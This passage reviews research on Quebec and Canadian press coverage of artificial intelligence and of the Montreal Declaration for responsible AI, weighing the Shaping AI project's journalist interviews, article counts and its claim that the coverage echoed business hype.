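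The critics' argument had hardened by 2021. Ravet had feared that ethics would become cosmetic if nothing followed. Martin (2021), in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, describes AI as the basis of a new strategy of capitalist accumulation, with an "ethical" framework used to answer objections. The title recalls Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy*. On this view, a declaration of principles is suspect even if a law follows it.

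The general AI law that Bengio anticipated in his defence was slow to arrive. The federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was still listed as a bill in a February 2024 reading list by the city's bar association, the Barreau de Montréal (2024), and it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Quebec has legislated on one point. Since September 2023, its privacy law has required businesses and public bodies to tell people when a machine alone has made a decision about them, and to give reasons on request. Whether Quebec or Ottawa had passed a general AI law by late 2026 is unconfirmed.

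## What studies of AI journalism in Quebec and Canada found

Shaping AI is a research project on how AI became a public issue, with teams in Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Canadian team, based at INRS and Concordia University, interviewed journalists and analysed ten years of newspaper articles. It studied AI news in general, so its figures do not measure coverage of the Declaration. But its main report discusses that coverage for a few pages and cites French-language news reports that searches of *Le Devoir* and *La Presse* had missed.

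### Fourteen journalists

The INRS master's thesis *Entre économie politique des controverses et visibilités controversées* (Blottière, 2022) examines how media coverage of AI took shape in Canada and Quebec from 2012 to 2021. It is based on 14 interviews that the team conducted in the summer of 2021.

*Entraîner l'actualité* (Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, 2023), the project's main report, describes interviews with 14 people from a list of about 60 candidates. Each answered 19 questions over one to two hours. Seven worked in French and seven in English, and nine lived in Quebec. Half covered technology, four business, two politics and one the arts. Thirteen were men and thirteen were white, which the team thinks reflects who covers AI in the established press.

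Only two of the 14 interviewees were business reporters working in French, too few to support firm conclusions about the business pages of Quebec's papers. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of them wrote about the Declaration.

Blottière concludes that journalists helped to inflate the excitement about AI when they should have acted as watchdogs, and that they treated its risks superficially. One interviewee remembered going after a "buzz word" that nobody knew, because novelty is what works in the media. This person knew that much of what they were calling AI wasn't really AI, but the label gave them mileage anyway. Blottière also points to a special issue of *Le Devoir* from 2019 about a "fourth revolution" that would transform all of society. Its examples included smartphones and 3D printing. (The prediction has aged better than the evidence for it.)

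The interviews also help explain why so much AI news took a business angle. One reporter had started out reviewing tablets and phones for gift guides, which ran in the business section. *La Presse* once gave technology its own section, but it did not attract advertisers, and after a few months the paper moved the subject back to its business pages. Newspapers had little money for specialists. The number of full-time journalists at Canadian newspapers had fallen from 13,500 in 2008 to 10,500.

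Blottière asks in one heading whether journalists have come to depend on experts from within the AI field. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, quote a reporter who saw no problem with this, asking who could be better placed to talk about AI than the person making it. The people who make an AI system are probably the best source on how it works but a poor one on whether the public should pay for it.

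According to the main report, reporters need "interactional expertise" to challenge experts' claims. The term, from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, means knowing a field well enough to talk with its specialists without being able to do their work. A reporter who lacks it can write down a computer scientist's predictions but can't easily question them.

### Five publications over ten years

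For the other half of the project, the team collected 7,244 articles published between 2012 and 2021. Just under half, 3,447, were in French.

| Publication | Language | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| *La Presse* | French | 2,295 |
| *Le Devoir* | French | 1,152 |
| *The Globe and Mail* | English | 2,788 |
| *Toronto Star* | English | 954 |
| *Maclean's* | English | 55 |

The team had wanted to study 13 outlets but could not afford them all. The French half of the sample therefore leaves out Radio-Canada, the Quebecor papers and every magazine, including *Relations*.

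The researchers used topic-modelling software to group articles that use similar words, then read the articles closest to each topic. They also used named-entity recognition software to count the people and organizations that the articles mention. A search for "IA", the French abbreviation for AI, also finds articles about the insurer iA Financial Group and video-game reviews that use the term for computer-controlled characters. The team kept these articles, so both analyses included them.

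The largest group of topics, with 2,526 articles, covered business, the economy and funding. Possible applications of AI came next, with 2,010. Dandurand and colleagues put the share of French articles that ran in business sections at nearly 45% in their summary, but at 33.39%, or 1,108 of 3,318 articles, in the body of the report. The second figure is preferable because the article counts behind it are given. The share also differed between the two papers, at 22.5% for *Le Devoir* and, by subtraction, about 39% for *La Presse*.

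These numbers don't fully support the team's claim that Canadian newspapers covered AI mainly as business. Business sections carried more AI articles than technology sections, but nearly two-thirds of *Le Devoir*'s AI articles ran in neither. The team also reports no significant difference between the French and English papers, but it could not compare their business sections because the English articles came without section labels.

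Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times, in 344 articles, and he was more prominent in the French papers than in the English ones. The most-cited critic of AI, the physicist Stephen Hawking, had 71 mentions, and no researcher who studies AI critically had more than 40.

This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, the 344 articles are less than 5% of the collection, and an article that mentions someone may not have interviewed them. Second, the team decided who counted as a critic. Hawking was known for warning that AI could end the human race. Yet when Bengio signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge treated the letter as both alarmism about a distant future and promotion of "responsible AI". The two warnings were not very different, although Bengio, unlike Hawking, had a career in the field to protect.

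### What the team found about the Declaration

The main report cites three French-language news articles about the Declaration or the consultation behind it. They show that both newspapers covered the project as news.

| Date | Newspaper | Headline | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2018 | *La Presse* | La déclaration de Montréal prend forme ("The Montreal Declaration takes shape") | Business |
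| 22 September 2018 | *Le Devoir* | Éthique de l'IA: les citoyens se prononcent ("AI ethics: citizens have their say") | Society |
| 5 December 2018 | *Le Devoir* | Développer l'intelligence artificielle sans déraper ("Developing AI without going off the rails") | Science |

The *La Presse* article, published during the library workshops, was an interview with the ethicist who coordinated the Declaration's scientific committee. According to Dandurand and colleagues, he briefly explained the dangers of AI, including job losses and the big platforms' monopoly over online communication, and then the benefits of a declaration. His warnings were fairly pointed for a business section, although they came from someone inside the project.

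Plamondon Emond's September article in *Le Devoir* covered the consultation, as its headline suggested. It reported on questions raised while the Declaration was being developed, such as bias and how far AI should enter into personal and political decisions. Rettino-Parazelli wrote the December article, two days after reporting on Montreal's share of the federal research chairs. The team cites it as an example of articles that focused on how the Declaration came about and what effects it might have.

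Dandurand and colleagues think that this coverage informed the public about ethics, but they complain that the press gave little space to why the guidelines were voluntary and why there were no regulations. This is the most direct academic finding on the subject, although it is a judgement based on reading rather than a count. The team could have counted how often the two newspapers mentioned the Declaration by searching for its name in the 3,447 French articles, since nearly any article about it would contain the words "intelligence artificielle".

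The researchers make one exception for Pierre Trudel, a law professor at Université de Montréal and *Le Devoir* columnist who repeatedly called for stronger privacy law. On 6 November 2018, four weeks before the final text came out, he wrote that Quebec wanted to lead in AI but that its authorities showed a "troubling" lack of interest in a legal framework with real guarantees. A year earlier, four days after the Forum closed, he had published a column called "L'intelligence artificielle « responsable »". The quotation marks around "responsible" suggest some doubt about the word, and the date suggests that he had the Forum in mind. The researchers cite this column among his calls for legal protection but don't describe what it says about the draft.

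The opinion pages look different when Trudel's columns are included. Unlike Goulet and Ravet, he wanted legal rules above all, and he had a regular newspaper column in which to call for them.

The team's own criticism of the Declaration goes further than any it found in the press. The team argues that the Declaration drew journalists' attention to values too vague to enforce, and gave universities, governments and companies a shared language for adopting AI quickly. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge make a similar point about responsible AI in general, which they call "vague, voluntary and toothless".

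This criticism is partly fair, because a newspaper has limited room for AI ethics and an article about ten principles that are easy to agree with takes up some of it. But the team offers no evidence that debate about regulation would have been livelier without the Declaration, and Bengio and Dilhac were themselves asking for laws. The criticism that the Declaration is vague also applies much more to its ten headings than to the clauses beneath them.

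The report also describes the project a little carelessly. It lists only nine of the ten principles, leaving out sustainable development, and describes a two-year consultation, though the whole project took thirteen months. Its claim that the organizers worked without social scientists who were critical of AI relies on an earlier article by Roberge and two others.

### Cold controversies

Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *Freezing out*, ask how people came to embrace a technology as disruptive as AI so uncritically. They describe AI in the established press as a "cold controversy", meaning that people disagree about it, sometimes strongly, but their disputes stay muted in the news.

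Self-driving cars are the clearest example in the project's main report. Between 2016 and 2018, newspapers often discussed whom a car should hit if a jogger jumped into the road. This is a version of the trolley problem, a philosopher's puzzle from 1967 about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. One journalist told the team that such debates never finish. The journalist said the press brings up the example and announces that people will have to think about it, "but it stops there".

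Reporters also asked about insurance, legal liability and public transit, but they seldom asked whether self-driving cars would arrive or who stood to gain from the belief that they would. There was less debate once the cars failed to appear on schedule. The Declaration's workshop story about self-driving cars was also based on the assumption that they would arrive.

Other AI stories became heated. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial-recognition tool from people's social-media pictures without their consent, and Canadian police forces used it in secret. When this became public, journalists and columnists called for stricter laws, and the company left Canada in 2020 during a privacy investigation. In Toronto, residents organized against Quayside, a project that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs dropped, also in 2020. In both cases, people opposed something specific that an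 identifiable company had done or proposed.

AI coverage in France's national newspapers followed a similar course. Technology companies, government figures and manufacturers dominated it in the late 2010s. Then the city of Nice tested facial recognition at its 2019 carnival, which gave critics a specific use of AI to oppose. From 2020 the left-leaning papers wrote more about facial recognition and civil liberties, while the right-leaning and business papers kept writing about innovation and the economy. Such a split would be hard to detect in Quebec because the collection has only two newspapers.

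The Declaration was unlikely to provoke heated controversy because it imposed no burden on anyone and, as Dandurand and colleagues remark, nobody campaigns for irresponsible AI.

### How far the coverage of 2017–2018 fits

The news articles mostly fit the pattern. Bengio was one of the writers of *Le Devoir*'s September set. The paper's uncritical December report on the research chairs matches the team's finding that public money for AI research attracted little scrutiny. None of the 14 interviewees raised the close ties between universities, companies and governments as a problem for democracy. Bengio's prominence is weaker evidence here than in AI news in general, because any reporter covering the Declaration would have called him.

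The articles' placement is less typical. *Le Devoir* filed its two under society and science, but three articles are too few to say much about either paper.

The opinion pieces fit less well, since *Le Devoir* gave Goulet a weekend page and Trudel a regular column. The team's method could easily overlook people like Goulet because it ranked names by how often they appeared. A scientist who gave fifty interviews would come near the top, while fifty critics who each published one essay would hardly show up. The count shows that no critic was nearly as prominent in these newspapers as Bengio, but not how much criticism their readers saw.
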